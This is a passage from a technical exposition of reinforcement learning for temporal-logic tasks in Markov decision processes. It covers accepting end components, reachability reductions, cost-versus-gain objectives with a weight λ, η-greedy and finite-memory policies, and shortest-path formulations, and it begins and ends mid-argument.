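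The wait between visits can be long. In a component with ten states, five equally likely actions in each and no random transitions, the bound $q$ is $0.2^9$, or about one in two million. The actual probability is usually higher, but Voloshin and colleagues concede that a policy of this kind may take exponential time to complete one loop between the office and the coffee room. The policy still satisfies the formula with probability 1, because the formula has no deadline.

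Randomness is convenient here but not necessary. In each state, a policy can choose an allowed action that has some chance of bringing the run a step closer to the accepting state. Randomness becomes useful when the lowest-cost loop in a component does not pass through the accepting state.

### The highest probability of success

Let $U$ be the set of all states in accepting components. Then

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{P}[\pi \models \varphi] \;=\; \max_\pi \mathbb{P}[\pi \text{ reaches } U].$$

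The left side cannot exceed the right, because with probability 1 every accepting run enters $U$. The two are equal because a policy can reach $U$ with the highest possible probability and, on entering an accepting component, switch to choosing at random among that component's allowed actions. Every run that reaches $U$ then satisfies the task with probability 1. The combined policy needs no memory beyond the product state, because each state belongs to at most one maximal end component and so determines which rule applies.

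The two maxima are equal, but the two probabilities can differ for a single policy, as they do for the robot that stays in the office. The equality is also about acceptance in the product, so it gives the true probability of satisfying the formula only if the automaton is good for MDPs.

Voloshin and colleagues prove a version of this for the optimal memoryless policy. Such a policy turns the product into a Markov chain, a process with no choices left. The chain almost surely settles in a recurrent class, a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. Each recurrent class with an accepting state lies in an accepting component. The argument above also covers policies with memory.

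### A leak of one in a hundred

Voloshin and colleagues illustrate the reduction with a diagram of two accepting components, A1 and A2, and one rejecting component, A3. The product below has the same shape, with numbers chosen for this example. A star marks an accepting state.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | a | x with probability 0.7, z with 0.3 |
| start | b | y* with probability 0.9, z with 0.1 |
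| x | forward | x* |
| x | shortcut | x* with probability 0.99, z with 0.01 |
| x* | back | x |
| y* | stay | y* |
| z | stay | z |

A1 consists of x and x* with the actions "forward" and "back", A2 of y* with "stay", and A3 of z with "stay". The starting state belongs to no end component, because no action leads back to it. The state z is a dead end, meaning the task can no longer be satisfied from there.

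Suppose the agent has reached A1 and takes the shortcut on every loop. The probability that it is still in A1 after $n$ loops is $0.99^n$, which is 0.37 after 100 loops, 0.007 after 500 and 0.00004 after 1,000. The probability that it stays in A1 for ever is 0, so this policy satisfies the task from A1 with probability 0, although it completes dozens of loops on average before it fails. Using the shortcut even once reduces the probability of success after choosing a from 0.7 to 0.693. A leak of one in a billion would have the same long-run effect, but it would take longer to show.

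The first condition in the definition excludes the shortcut from A1's allowed actions because it can lead to z, which is outside A1. Voloshin and colleagues justify this by arguing that taking such an action reduces the probability of success, but the definition excludes every action that can leave the component, regardless of where it leads. If the shortcut could lead to y* instead of z, an agent could keep using it and still satisfy the task with probability 1, because it would end up in A2. Excluding the shortcut would then leave the highest probability of success unchanged but could raise the cost.

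Only the choice at the start remains. Action a reaches an accepting component with probability 0.7 and action b with probability 0.9. An agent that chooses a with probability $\theta$ and b otherwise succeeds with probability at most $0.9 - 0.2\,\theta$. The agent therefore achieves the maximum, 0.9, by choosing b and then staying in A2.

### Computing the components

The basic algorithm for finding maximal end components takes the graph whose edges are the possible transitions and divides it into strongly connected components, which are the largest sets of states within which every state can reach every other. It then deletes every action that could lead out of its component, and any state that has no actions left. These deletions can leave a component no longer strongly connected, so the algorithm repeats both steps on the remaining graph until there is nothing to delete.

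In the room example, the first division puts (out, 0) and (in, 0) together, (out, 2) and (in, 2) together, and (out, 1) and (in, 1) each on its own. The algorithm then deletes the jumps, which are "enter" in (out, 1) and "rest" in (in, 1). This leaves (out, 1) with no actions, so it is removed too. The next round deletes nothing, and the three components in the earlier table remain.

*Symbolic Algorithms for Graphs and Markov Decision Processes with Fairness Objectives* (2018) proves the method correct by showing that every end component always lies within one of the sets that the algorithm has finished with or still has to examine. An end component is strongly connected, so it lies within a single strongly connected component. An action that can leave that strongly connected component cannot be one of the end component's allowed actions, so the algorithm can safely delete it.

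Let $n$ be the number of vertices of the graph and $m$ the number of edges. Finding strongly connected components takes time linear in the size of the graph, but the basic algorithm for maximal end components may have to do so many times. The 2011 paper on Büchi games reduced the total time to $O(n^2)$. According to *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018), the best bound by then was $O(\min(n^2, m^{1.5}))$, due to Chatterjee and Henzinger. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (2019) reduced the expected time to $m$ times logarithmic factors. Its algorithm updates the strongly connected components after each deletion instead of recomputing them.

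Verification tools often store large sets of states symbolically, as decision diagrams rather than lists, and operate on whole sets at once. In *INTERLEAVE*, Bansal and Singh (2025) cite an evaluation in which the basic method ran faster in this setting than newer algorithms with better worst-case bounds. Their own algorithm improves on the basic method by deleting actions earlier. It picks a state $v$ and computes the set $F$ of all states reachable from $v$. No path leads out of $F$, so an action that can enter $F$ from outside belongs to no end component, and the algorithm deletes it before dividing the rest of the graph. Both methods have the same worst-case bound on the number of symbolic operations, but on 368 standard benchmarks with a limit of 240 seconds each, the new algorithm solved 19 more than the basic method and was 3.81 times as fast on average on the 149 that both solved.

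Once a program has the maximal end components, finding the accepting ones only requires checking each for an accepting state.

### Computing the probability of reaching them

What remains is to find the highest probability $v(s)$ of reaching $U$ from each state $s$. One method is a linear program, which minimises a sum subject to linear inequalities:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_s v(s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad v(s) \ge \sum_{s'} P(s,u,s')\,v(s') \ \text{ for all } s \notin U \text{ and all } u,$$

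with $v(s)=1$ in $U$ and $v(s)\ge 0$ elsewhere. The inequalities require $v(s)$ to be at least what each action achieves. In the example with the leak, they are

$$v(\text{start}) \ge 0.7 + 0.3\,v(z), \qquad v(\text{start}) \ge 0.9 + 0.1\,v(z), \qquad v(z) \ge v(z).$$

The last inequality holds for every value, so setting both values to 1 would also satisfy all the inequalities. Minimising gives $v(z)=0$ and $v(\text{start})=0.9$, which are the true probabilities.

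Value iteration is an alternative that starts with $v_0(s)=1$ in $U$ and $v_0(s)=0$ elsewhere. It then repeats the update

$$v_{k+1}(s) = \max_u \sum_{s'} P(s,u,s')\,v_k(s')$$

for states outside $U$. After $k$ rounds, $v_k(s)$ is the highest probability of reaching $U$ within $k$ steps. For the robot outside the room, this is $1-0.2^{\,k-1}$ for $k \geq 2$, since the robot can try to enter $k-1$ times and needs one step for the jump. The values are 0.8 after two rounds, 0.96 after three and 0.992 after four. They approach 1 without reaching it, and a small change from one round to the next does not by itself guarantee that the remaining error is small.

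A second iteration that starts from 1 and decreases would provide an upper bound, but end components outside $U$ can prevent it from converging. In the example with the leak, z's only successor is z itself, so its upper bound stays at 1. The upper bound for the start therefore also stays at 1, while the lower bound is already 0.9. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example in which the two bounds stop at 0.5 and 1. The remedy is to merge each maximal end component into one state and keep only the actions that can leave it. Merging is safe because an agent can get from any state in a maximal end component to any other with probability 1, so all of them have the same highest probability of reaching $U$. A3 has no action that leaves it, so after merging its upper bound is 0.

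The values alone are also not always enough to choose a policy. In the room example, both (in, 0) and (in, 1) have value 1, so "hold" and "jump" look equally good in (in, 0), but a policy that always holds there never reaches $U$. The policy has to choose, among the actions with the best value, one that makes progress towards $U$.

### What depends on the exact probabilities

The support of a decision process is the set of transitions whose probability is above zero. The support alone determines the maximal end components, which of them are accepting, and the actions an agent may take inside them. The proof of the reduction uses probabilities such as $p$ and $q$, but it relies only on their being positive.

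The support also determines which states have value 0, meaning that no path leads from them to $U$, and which have value 1. Palasamudram and colleagues make this point for all tasks of this type and note that graph algorithms can find the states with value 1 efficiently. In the room example, the robot can therefore find an optimal policy without knowing whether an attempt to enter succeeds with probability 0.8 or 0.08.

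Exact probabilities matter when the highest probability of success lies strictly between 0 and 1. In the example with the leak, the support alone doesn't distinguish actions a and b, since each may reach an accepting component and each may end in z. The agent needs the figures 0.7 and 0.9 to choose between them. For a learner that has to discover the support from samples, missing the leak in A1 is more dangerous than a small error in these figures. The small error changes the estimated value of each action at most slightly, but if the learner misses the leak, a policy that seems certain to succeed from A1 can actually fail with probability 1.

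### Origins in probabilistic model checking

The reduction comes from probabilistic model checking, the automatic verification of systems that behave partly at random. Early methods from the 1980s checked only whether a program satisfies a property with probability 1. Palasamudram and colleagues trace the method for calculating the highest probability of satisfying a property to a 1995 paper by Courcoubetis and Yannakakis. It first finds the states from which an agent can succeed with probability 1, then maximises the probability of reaching them. These can include states outside $U$, such as (out, 0) and (in, 0) in the room example, from which the robot can reach (in, 1) with certainty. The maximum probability of reaching this larger set is the same as that of reaching $U$, because an agent that has reached the larger set can go on to $U$ with probability 1.

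Hahn and colleagues credit Luca de Alfaro with the general properties of end components, including that some strategy stays in an end component for ever and tries every allowed action in every state. Voloshin and colleagues use the algorithm for maximal end components in *Principles of Model Checking* (2008), a textbook by Christel Baier and Joost-Pieter Katoen. By 2018, when Baier, de Alfaro and colleagues surveyed the field in *Model Checking Probabilistic Systems*, the standard approach combined automata, graph algorithms and numerical optimisation. They add that the linear programs and the harder graph algorithms make large state spaces a more serious obstacle than in verification without probabilities.

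The reduction of satisfaction to reachability was well established before 2022, and Hahn and colleagues had already adapted it in 2018 to learners that do not know the transition probabilities. Their method maximises the probability of success regardless of cost. Voloshin and colleagues added the cost objective and a bound on the number of samples. Besides the equality above, their proof therefore has to show that an optimal policy can stay in any accepting component it enters without raising the cost. This may be false if the policy could go on to reach a cheaper accepting component.

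## What the cheapest satisfying policy is, and why it may only be approached

The total cost is infinite and the long-run average leaves out the cost of reaching the component, so neither is enough to compare accepting components. Voloshin and colleagues therefore measure the cost of the route and the long-run average cost separately and combine them using a weight the user chooses.

### The route, the long run and the exchange rate between them

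Under a fixed memoryless policy $\pi$, a run settles in a recurrent class with probability 1. All states outside these classes are transient. Let $\kappa_\tau$ be the step with which a run $\tau$ leaves the transient states, after which it never returns to them. The transient cost $J$ and the gain $g$ are

$$J_\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\kappa_\tau} C(s_t,u_t)\,\Big|\,\tau\models\varphi\Big],\qquad g_\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}C(s_t,u_t)\,\Big|\,\tau\models\varphi\Big],$$

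where $u_t$ is the action at step $t$. The condition $\tau\models\varphi$ restricts both averages to runs that satisfy the task. $J$ is the expected cost of the route, and $g$ is the expected cost per step in the long run.

Each accepting component $A_i$ has a single lowest achievable gain $g_i$, wherever the run enters it, because the agent can get from any state of the component to any other and a one-time cost does not change a long-run average. Suppose a policy reaches $A_i$ with probability $p_i$, achieves $g_i$ there, and satisfies the task with total probability $p=\sum_i p_i$. Its gain is $g_\pi=\sum_i (p_i/p)\,g_i$. For example, if a policy has probability 0.3 of reaching a component with gain 2, probability 0.6 of reaching one with gain 5, and probability 0.1 of failing, its gain is $(0.3\cdot 2+0.6\cdot 5)/0.9=4$.

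Let $\Pi_{\max}$ be the set of probability-optimal policies. For a weight $\lambda\ge 0$, the objective is

$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi_{\max}}\big(J_\pi+\lambda g_\pi\big),$$

and a policy that attains this minimum is the $\pi^*$ of the guarantee. Voloshin and colleagues state the guarantee itself for a slightly different quantity, which includes the probability of satisfaction as a factor:

$$V_\pi=\mathbb{P}[\pi\models\varphi]\,\big(J_\pi+\lambda g_\pi\big).$$

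The extra factor in $V$ does not change the ranking of policies in $\Pi_{\max}$, because they all have the same probability of satisfaction. If that probability is 0.9, costs of 10 and 12 become 9 and 10.8. $V$ is easier to compute than a conditional expectation because it is an ordinary expectation over all runs, with failing runs counted as zero. However, minimising $V$ over all policies would favour failure, since a policy that nearly always fails has a value of $V$ near zero. If no policy can satisfy the task at all, $J$ and $g$ are undefined because there are no satisfying runs to average over.

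In the packet example, the safe policy takes one step at cost 1 and incurs cost $R$ per step once the packet has arrived. Voloshin and colleagues obtain $J=1$, $g=R$ and $V=(1+\lambda R)(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of theft. None of these depends on $S$, the cost of a stolen packet. The policy that always leaks the packet never satisfies the task, so it is not in $\Pi_{\max}$, whatever the costs.

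For the robot that must eventually stay in a room forever, the constraint raises the average cost from 1 to 2 per step. The robot needs 1.25 attempts on average to enter, at a cost of 1 each, and then holds its position at a cost of 2 per step, so $J=1.25$ and $g=2$. Without the task, it could rest whenever it is inside and walk back in whenever it slips out, at an average cost of 1 per step.

Since $J$ is a cost and $g$ is a cost per step, $\lambda$ is a number of steps. The sum $J+\lambda g$ is roughly the cost of the route plus the next $\lambda$ steps. Suppose a robot can work from a near depot, with $J=5$ and $g=3$, or a far one, with $J=45$ and $g=1$, and is certain to reach whichever it chooses.

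| λ | Near depot, 5 + 3λ | Far depot, 45 + λ | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 | near |
| 10 | 35 | 55 | near |
| 20 | 65 | 65 | equal |
| 100 | 305 | 145 | far |

A designer who expects the robot to work for about a thousand steps before replacement has a reason to set $\lambda$ near a thousand. With $\lambda=0$, the robot would choose the near depot even if working there had a very high cost per step.

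### Costs that the objective leaves out

The probability of satisfaction always takes priority over cost. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.900 at a cost of a million is preferred to one that succeeds with probability 0.899 at a cost of 1. The weight $\lambda$ doesn't affect this, since it only trades one kind of cost against the other.

The restriction to satisfying runs is harder to defend. Suppose two routes both reach an accepting component with probability 0.9. The first costs 10, whether it succeeds or fails. The second costs 9 when it succeeds and 1,000 when it fails, because the robot drives a long way before its battery dies. The second route is better under this objective because it costs less on satisfying runs, even though its average cost over all runs is 108.1, compared with 10 for the first.

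Leaving failing runs out avoids a problem with infinite totals. Voloshin and colleagues assume that every step has a strictly positive cost, so a run stuck in a dead end has an infinite total. Any policy with some chance of failure would then have an infinite expected total, and such policies could not be compared by their totals. Counting a failing run's costs only up to its entry into the dead end would usually avoid this problem too, and it would rank the two routes in the order most people would want.

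A probability-optimal policy cannot lower its measured cost by abandoning runs that accumulate a high cost. From every state it reaches, it must still succeed with the highest probability available from there. Otherwise, changing its behaviour from that state onward would raise its overall probability of success.

$J$ also depends on where a policy's recurrent states begin. Suppose the entrance to an accepting component is ten steps from the lowest-cost loop, and each step costs 100. A policy that walks to the loop and stays there passes through the entrance once, so the walk adds 1,000 to $J$. If the policy instead has a tiny probability of returning to the entrance, the entrance and the path to the loop become recurrent, and $J$ stops counting at the entrance. $J$ then omits the 1,000, although the agent still incurs it on its first walk, and $g$ can rise by an arbitrarily small amount.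 The proof of the main theorem uses this effect to argue that $J$ can only fall when the best policy's behaviour in a component is replaced with behaviour that makes the whole component recurrent. For a user with a small $\lambda$, who cares about the cost of getting started, the reported $J$ can be much too low.

### How large λ has to be

Some users care only about the long run. Voloshin and colleagues prove as a corollary that, above some value $\lambda^*$, minimising $J+\lambda g$ also gives the lowest gain among probability-optimal policies. Let $\pi'$ have the lowest gain, and let $\pi$ have a higher one. For $\pi$ to do at least as well on the combined objective, it would have to satisfy

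$$\lambda\,(g_\pi-g_{\pi'})\;\le\;J_{\pi'}-J_\pi\;\le\;\max_{\tilde\pi}J_{\tilde\pi}.$$

This is impossible for every such $\pi$ once $\lambda$ exceeds

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\max_{\tilde\pi} J_{\tilde\pi}}{\min_{\pi:\,g_\pi\ne g_{\pi'}}\,(g_\pi-g_{\pi'})}.$$

For the two depots the formula gives $45/2=22.5$. The true changeover is at 20, since the bound drops the cost of the near route.

Taken literally, the formula often gives no finite number. In the paper, both expressions range over all memoryless policies, including randomised ones, so there may be no largest $J$. For example, the robot that has just entered its room could hold its position with probability $1-\delta$ and make the automaton's jump with probability $\delta$. It would satisfy the task with probability 1, and its transient cost would be $1.25+2(1-\delta)/\delta$, which is 199.25 for $\delta=0.01$ and grows without limit as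 $\delta$ shrinks. There may also be no smallest non-zero gap for the denominator, because randomised policies can have gains arbitrarily close to the lowest one. The corollary makes sense if one gives each component its lowest achievable gain and compares only deterministic routes to the components. There are finitely many such routes, so there is a largest $J$ and a smallest non-zero gap.

Even then, the learner lacks the knowledge needed to check that $\lambda$ is large enough. If the depots' gains differed by 0.001 instead of 2, $\lambda^*$ would be 45,000. A learner that estimates gains from samples cannot distinguish a very small difference from none, and the paper's worst-case bound on $J$ grows exponentially with the number of product states. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficient $\lambda$ may not be verifiable in practice. Choosing an enormous value as a precaution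 increases the number of samples that their guarantee requires inside the components, which grows with $\lambda^2$.

### Two loops and no best policy

The objective assumes that a lowest-cost policy exists in $\Pi_{\max}$. Voloshin and colleagues show why one may not exist, using an accepting component with two loops. The agent moves from state x to state y at a cost of 4. From y it can return to x for another 4, or go to the accepting state and then back to x at a cost of 7 per step. The short loop takes two steps and costs 8, while the long loop takes three steps and costs 18.

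If the agent chooses the long loop with probability $q$ each time it is in y, a loop costs $8+10q$ on average and takes $2+q$ steps. The gain is the ratio of the two,

$$g(q)=\frac{8+10q}{2+q}.$$

Between two visits to the accepting state, the agent makes $(1-q)/q$ short loops on average and one long loop, so the expected time between visits is $2(1-q)/q+3$.

| q | Gain | Expected steps between accepting visits | Probability of satisfying the task |
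|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.20 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4.29 | 21 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 4.03 | 201 | 1 |
| 0 | 4.00 | no further visits | 0 |

Every positive $q$ gives a probability-optimal policy, and halving $q$ always lowers the gain. The gain changes continuously as $q$ approaches 0 and reaches its lowest value, 4, at $q=0$, but there the probability of satisfying the task jumps from 1 to 0. So no memoryless policy both achieves a gain of 4 and satisfies the task.

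One trip round the long loop costs 18, while three steps in the short loop would cost 12, so each accepting visit adds 6. If $T$ is the expected time between visits, the gain is $4+6/T$, and halving its excess over 4 requires doubling $T$.

For the uniform policy, with $q=0.5$, the paper gives a cost of 5 because it weights the two loops' average costs per step, 4 and 6, equally. But the agent takes the two loops equally often, so it spends three of every five steps in the longer one, and the correct average is $0.4\times4+0.6\times6=5.2$. The error does not affect the argument, because both figures are above 4.

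The lack of an optimal policy matters for how the theorem is stated. According to a footnote in the paper, the optimal policy may not be deterministic but can be very nearly so. In the two-loop component there is no optimal policy, deterministic or not, so the $\pi^*$ in the guarantee does not exist. The guarantee still makes sense if $V_{\pi^*}$ stands for the greatest lower bound on the cost of probability-optimal policies, because the cost only has to be within $\epsilon_V$ of that value. The component with the expensive entrance also has no optimal policy, but for a different reason. Even if its cheapest loop contains an accepting state, returning to the entrance less and less often keeps lowering the combined cost without reaching the bound.

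The experiments give little evidence of how well the method handles this trade-off, because Voloshin and colleagues set the cost of every action to 1 in all five test tasks. Every policy that stays in an accepting component then has a gain of 1, so any policy that satisfies the task has the lowest possible gain.

### Nearly greedy policies and the robot that stands still

The remedy in the 2022 algorithm is to find the policy with the lowest gain in the component, whether or not it satisfies the task, and then add a little randomness. An η-greedy policy follows this greedy policy with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise picks uniformly among the component's allowed actions:

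$$\pi_\eta=(1-\eta)\,\pi_{\text{greedy}}+\eta\,\mathrm{Unif}.$$

With two actions available in y, choosing $\eta=0.02$ gives $q=0.01$ and a gain of 4.03. For any $\eta>0$, the policy uses all of the component's allowed actions and no others, so the probability of satisfaction does not fall and the cost rises only slightly.

Voloshin and colleagues prove that for every tolerance there is a threshold $\eta^*$ below which the gain is within that tolerance of the greedy policy's gain. The gain solves a system of linear equations whose coefficients are the transition probabilities and costs under the policy. Adding the random actions changes these coefficients by amounts proportional to $\eta$, so a small enough $\eta$ changes the solution by as little as required. How small $\eta$ must be depends on how sensitive the solution is to the coefficients. If the greedy policy takes a very long time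 to return to its low-cost loop after a deviation, even rare deviations add substantially to the cost.

A bound on the gain does not limit how long the agent takes to make progress. In the paper's version of the office-and-coffee task, the robot moves on a grid of two rows and five columns, with the rooms in the two upper corners. It can move in four directions or do nothing, and every action costs 1, so standing still costs as much as moving. The algorithm returned a policy that does nothing most of the time and occasionally takes a random action. Only these random actions move the robot between the rooms.

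The paper describes the time per loop as exponential, but this depends on what the greedy policy does after a deviation. If it stands still in every cell, the robot makes a random walk in which it moves only on random actions, taken with probability $\eta$ at each step. If moving into a wall leaves the robot in place, uniformly random actions complete a loop from the office to the coffee room and back in about 118 steps on average. The η-greedy robot therefore takes about $118/\eta$ steps, or 11,800 for $\eta=0.01$. This is far slower than the direct route, which takes 8 steps, but it is not exponential.

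The wait can grow exponentially with distance if the robot has one cheapest resting place. Suppose standing in the office costs slightly less than anything else, so the greedy policy returns there after every deviation. The coffee room is four cells away, and the robot needs four particular deviations in a row to reach it by the shortest path. Each has probability $\eta/5$, so for $\eta=0.01$ the probability of all four is $0.002^4$, or about one in 60 billion. Every extra cell of distance multiplies the wait by 500.

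One of the two remedies Voloshin and colleagues suggest is to write deadlines into the formula. Their second version of the task requires the robot to be in the office after one step, in the coffee room five steps later, in the office after another five steps, and so on for ever. The resulting policy completes a loop in 10 steps. This works on their grid because every move succeeds. If each leg had at least a 1% chance of being late whatever the robot did, the probability of $n$ punctual legs would be at most $0.99^n$, which tends to 0. Every policy would then satisfy the formula with probability 0, so the formula could not distinguish a usually punctual robot from a broken one.

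The other remedy is to choose costs that favour frequent visits to accepting states. Suppose the first action after each completed round costs 0.5 instead of 1. The direct loop then costs 7.5 over 8 steps, an average of 0.94, and the greedy policy walks. Any reduction in that action's cost would work here, because all policies had the same gain before.

A small discount is not enough in the two-loop component. If leaving the accepting state costs 2 instead of 7, the long loop still averages 4.33, and the agent still spends nearly all its time in the short one. The cost has to fall below 1 before the long loop has the lower average cost. The designer therefore has to adjust costs by hand again, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary, and the costs no longer measure only hours or joules. This adjustment is much less dangerous than before, because a badly chosen discount can make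 the agent slow but cannot make it prefer a policy that fails the task. In one of the comparison methods, a discount for any progress in the automaton can lead the agent to cycle through non-accepting automaton states forever.

### What memory can achieve

A policy that remembers its past can reach the lowest gain exactly. In the two-loop component, let the agent make one short loop before its first long one, two before the second, three before the third, and so on. After $N$ long loops, its average cost per step is

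$$\frac{4N(N+1)+18N}{N(N+1)+3N}=\frac{4N+22}{N+4},$$

which is 4.43 for $N=10$, 4.06 for $N=100$ and 4.006 for $N=1000$. The average tends to 4, and the agent visits the accepting state infinitely often. It needs unlimited memory because it has to count ever longer sequences of short loops.

Kazemi and colleagues use a smaller example to prove that finite memory is sometimes insufficient. The agent earns 1 per step while it stays in a state without the label a and nothing while it stays in one with it, and its task is GF a. Any finite-memory policy that satisfies the task with probability 1 spends some fixed share $f>0$ of its steps in the state labelled a in the long run, so it earns at most $1-f$ per step. A policy with unlimited memory can satisfy the task and still average 1 per step. If the agent takes a fixed number $k$ of rewarded steps between visits to the state labelled a, it averages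 $k/(k+2)$ per step, so $k=198$ is enough to come within 0.01 of the maximum.

It is doubtful whether the exact optimum is worth having. In the two-loop example, the optimal policy with unlimited memory waits $2n+3$ steps for its $n$th accepting visit, so after a million steps the visits are about 2,000 steps apart and becoming rarer. A designer who wants the task done at a reasonable rate would prefer almost any policy in the table above. Using a counter to fix the number of short loops makes every wait the same length, which is a practical advantage over random choice even at the same average cost. With random choice at $q=0.01$, the average wait is 201 steps, but about one wait in twelve exceeds 500.

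Kazemi and colleagues also construct near-optimal policies with finite memory. They maximise the long-run average reward among the policies most likely to satisfy a task, without a term for the route. Their method adds one bit to the product. While the bit is 0, the agent receives its normal reward, and at every step the bit changes to 1 with a small probability $r$. The agent then receives a penalty at every step until it takes an accepting transition, which resets the bit to 0. A policy that maximises the average reward in this larger model collects reward most of the time and heads for an accepting transition whenever the bit changes to 1. For every $\varepsilon>0$, a small enough $r$ and large enough penalties produce a policy that satisfies the task with the highest possible probability and whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

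The extra bit removes the exponential wait. An η-greedy robot reaches the coffee room only through a series of accidental deviations, but a robot with the bit needs one random event and then walks there directly. With $r=0.01$, it starts a new round after about 100 steps on average, however far apart the rooms are. The loss of reward is on the order of $r$ times the trip length. The bit seems clearly better than the 2022 algorithm's remedy for tasks in which the lowest-cost behaviour is far from an accepting state.

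In tests of the construction on seven small environments with 2 to 28 states, the learned policies all satisfied the task with probability 1. The average reward was 0.999 in the two-state example above, where the best possible value is 1, and between −0.100 and 0.004 in the other six, where the best is 0. The settings were tuned by hand for each environment, so the results show that the method can work but not how easily.

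Another theorem makes these policies exactly optimal by letting $r$ fall towards 0 over time. As stated, it allows any sequence of probabilities that tends to 0, but some sequences fall too fast. If $r$ is $1/2^i$ at step $i$, the expected total number of changes to 1 is finite, so with probability 1 the bit eventually stops changing and the agent stops visiting accepting transitions. A sequence such as $1/i$ falls slowly enough to avoid this.

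The setting of Kazemi and colleagues is also narrower than that of the 2022 paper. Their environments are communicating, which means the agent can get from any state to any other (an extension allows some states that the agent eventually leaves for good). Their tasks are absolute liveness properties, so a satisfying run still satisfies the task when any finite sequence of labels is added before it. FG a and GF(o and XF c) have this property. G safe does not, because one unsafe label at the start violates it. Under these conditions the agent can recover from any mistake, and the highest probability of satisfaction is either 0 or 1. When it is 1, averaging over only the satisfying runs is the same as averaging over all runs, so the costs of failing runs are no longer a problem.

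### Requiring a probability instead of maximising it

A designer could also set a minimum probability of success and minimise cost subject to it. Suppose that, in the earlier example, action a costs 1 and reaches an accepting component with probability 0.7, while action b costs 100 and reaches one with probability 0.9. Under the 2022 objective, the agent always chooses b. If a probability of 0.8 is acceptable, the agent can choose between them by tossing a fair coin, which gives a success probability of 0.8 and an average cost of 50.5 over all runs. The threshold makes cost and probability comparable, but it is one more number for the designer to choose, and the problem has no solution if it exceeds the true maximum probability of success.

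Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, study a problem of this type in which both quantities are probabilities. The agent maximises the probability of visiting a set $F$ infinitely often, subject to visiting another set $F'$ infinitely often with probability at least $q$. For instance, a robot might service a group of locations as reliably as possible while always returning to its charging station with at least a required probability. They credit Etessami and colleagues (2008) and Forejt and colleagues (2011) with studying several temporal objectives at once in environments with known transition probabilities.

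Thresholds change the kind of policy the agent needs. In one of their examples, the agent can wait in its starting state or leave it, and leaving leads with equal probability to a target or to a bad state. The agent must avoid the bad state with probability at least 0.9, so it should leave with a total probability of exactly 0.2. No memoryless policy does this, because an agent that leaves with a fixed positive probability at each step eventually leaves with probability 1, and one that leaves with probability 0 at each step never leaves. The solution is to choose between two policies at random before the run begins. With probability 0.2 the agent follows a policy that leaves, and with probability 0.8 it follows one that waits for ever.

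In a second example, the agent starts at a junction between $F$ and $F'$ and returns to it after each visit. A deterministic memoryless policy visits the same set every time, so if the agent chooses randomly between two such policies at the start, its probabilities of visiting $F$ and $F'$ infinitely often add up to 1. A policy that alternates between the sets visits both infinitely often with probability 1, and it can do this with one bit of memory that records which set the agent visited last.

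| Problem | Policies that suffice on the product or the given model |
|---|---|
| Highest probability of satisfying a task | deterministic, memoryless |
| The same, then a cost within ε of the lowest gain | randomised, memoryless |
| The same, then exactly the lowest gain | unlimited memory in some cases |
| Reaching one set, with a required probability of reaching another | randomised, memoryless |
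| Reaching one set, with a required probability of avoiding another | one initial random choice between two deterministic memoryless policies |
| Visiting one set infinitely often, with a required probability for another | one initial random choice between two deterministic policies with one extra bit |

Wagner and colleagues attribute the fourth result to Etessami and colleagues and prove the last one themselves. They also show that an initial random choice between two randomised memoryless policies is enough for the last problem. An exact optimum therefore exists whenever some policy meets the threshold. The objective in their problem depends only on whether the agent visits a set infinitely often, not on how frequently, so the agent gains nothing by making its visits ever rarer.

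## Finding the cheapest route to the accepting components

Suppose we know the transition probabilities, and a program has found the accepting components $A_1,\ldots,A_k$ and the lowest gain $g_i$ of each. It still has to choose a route from the starting state. Voloshin and colleagues treat each accepting component as a destination with a final cost of $\lambda g_i$, added on arrival. The total cost of a run that reaches $A_i$ is then the sum of its step costs plus $\lambda g_i$, in line with the objective $J+\lambda g$. Choosing the route becomes a stochastic shortest path problem, in which the aim is to reach a target set at the lowest expected total cost.

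### The Bellman equation

Let $v(s)$ be the lowest expected cost that the agent still has to pay from product state $s$. It satisfies

$$v(s)=\begin{cases}\lambda g_i & \text{if } s\in A_i,\\[2pt] \min_u\Big[C(s,u)+\sum_{s'}P(s,u,s')\,v(s')\Big] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The second line is the Bellman equation. It adds the cost of one action to the average cost from the next state and minimises this sum over the actions. Value iteration solves it in the same way as the equation for probabilities, with the final costs held fixed. The policy then takes an action that attains the minimum in each state.

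For the robot that must eventually stay in a room, the accepting component is (in, 1), with gain 2. With $\lambda=10$ its final cost is 20. Jumping from (in, 0) is free, so $v(\text{in},0)=20$. From outside, each attempt to enter costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.8:

$$v(\text{out},0)=1+0.8\cdot 20+0.2\,v(\text{out},0),$$

which gives 21.25, the sum of $J=1.25$ and $\lambda g=20$. The costs also remove an ambiguity in the calculation of probabilities, where "hold" and "jump" looked equally good in (in, 0). Holding once costs 2 and leaves the robot where it was, so it can never attain the minimum.

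This works because no loop is free: every environment action has a positive cost, and a run contains at most one jump.

### Why dead ends need a price

The standard theory of shortest paths under uncertainty assumes that some policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) point out in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* that value iteration fails to converge without this assumption. In the room example, (out, 2) is a dead end, so the remaining cost from there is infinite. This infinite cost does not distort the choice of policy, because the robot can avoid the dead end, and the cost correctly rules out jumping before the robot is inside.

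A problem arises when every policy has some chance of failure. In the earlier example, action a costs 1 and reaches an accepting component with probability 0.7, while action b costs 100 and reaches one with probability 0.9. All other runs end in z, where each step costs 1. With $\lambda=0$, the equation for z is $v(z)=1+v(z)$, which has no finite solution, so the agent cannot compare the two actions.

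Voloshin and colleagues restore finite values with a cap. They choose a number $\bar V$ that bounds the cost of a route, divide it by the tolerated loss of satisfaction probability $\epsilon_\varphi$, and let no value exceed the result. Writing $M=\bar V/\epsilon_\varphi$, the equation outside the components becomes

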